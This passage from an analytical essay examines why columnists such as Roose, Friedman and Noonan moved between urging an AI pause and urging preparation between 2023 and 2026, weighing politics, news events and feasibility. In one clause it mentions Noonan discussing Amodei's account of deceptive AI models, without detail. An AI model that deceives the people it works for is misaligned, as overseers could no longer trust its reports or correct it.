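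Official hostility was not enough to silence columnists, however. In September 2026, according to The American Conservative, Trump accused Amodei in a post of promoting "a SICK conspiracy" against AI, and a White House memo portrayed Amodei as the founder of a cult. Friedman and Roose asked for a slowdown that same month. Hostility from Washington also doesn't easily explain Hague's position, because he was urging faster AI adoption in Britain in January 2025, before the new administration had done much about AI. Comparing columnists in countries whose governments stayed friendly to regulation would be a better test. If they also stopped asking for a pause in 2025, American politics was not the main reason.

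Preparing for AGI may simply be easier to defend than stopping it. Roose's March 2025 argument held even if AGI was ten years further off than he thought, and Noonan could recommend retraining without settling whether machines would ever turn against people. But this was equally true in 2023 and in September 2026, when columnists asked for a slowdown anyway, so something else must have changed what they thought was worth asking for.

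In his last column for The New York Times, Roose writes that he had worried about the pace of AI for years, but until recently doing anything concrete to slow it had seemed almost impossible. Calls from executives and ordinary employees for a coordinated pause made him reconsider. He therefore demanded a slowdown years after he began to worry, once he thought somebody might agree to it. This is one columnist's recollection, though Friedman's change of mind between 2025 and 2026 is consistent with it.

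Roose also recommended *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, as a strategy that could work. The plan proposes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. In July, Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* had said that the plan brought back the mood of early 2023. The newsletter objected to the plan's economics, in which output grows by 50 per cent in 2032 while employment falls towards 12 per cent. The plan shows that people in the AI safety community were arguing for a long delay two months before Coxon resigned.

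News events explain when the columns appeared, since columnists are supposed to write about what readers are discussing. In February 2026 Noonan and the Inquirer both quoted a viral post by the AI executive Matt Shumer, who had found that AI could now do the technical part of his job. In September the Hindustan Times columnist apologised because his column of the 8th, published a few hours before Coxon's post, was about something else. Sharp called the ten days that followed "absurd and irresponsible".

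An event can prompt columnists to write about AI that week, but what they fear still depends more on what they already care about. Shumer's post was about work, and the Inquirer column mostly kept to that subject, while Noonan discussed it alongside Amodei's account of deceptive models. After *AI 2027* appeared, Douthat asked its lead author about the end of humanity, and Noonan wrote about accountants.

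Columnists' drafts and messages to editors would show whether they considered asking for a pause in 2025 and decided against it. If they never considered it, familiarity is the more likely explanation. If they dropped it because nobody in Washington would listen, politics and the appeal of a modest demand are more likely, and those two may be impossible to separate. The months after September 2026 also offer a public test. If news events matter most, calls for a slowdown should fade unless something else goes wrong. If columnists ask for what they think they can get, the calls should last as long as executives and politicians keep supporting a slowdown. By late September the Hindustan Times writer thought the excitement was already passing. Noonan devoted a whole column to AI in October, *History Raises Its Eyebrows at the Week in AI*, but in early November she gave it a single sentence in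 a column about the midterm elections.
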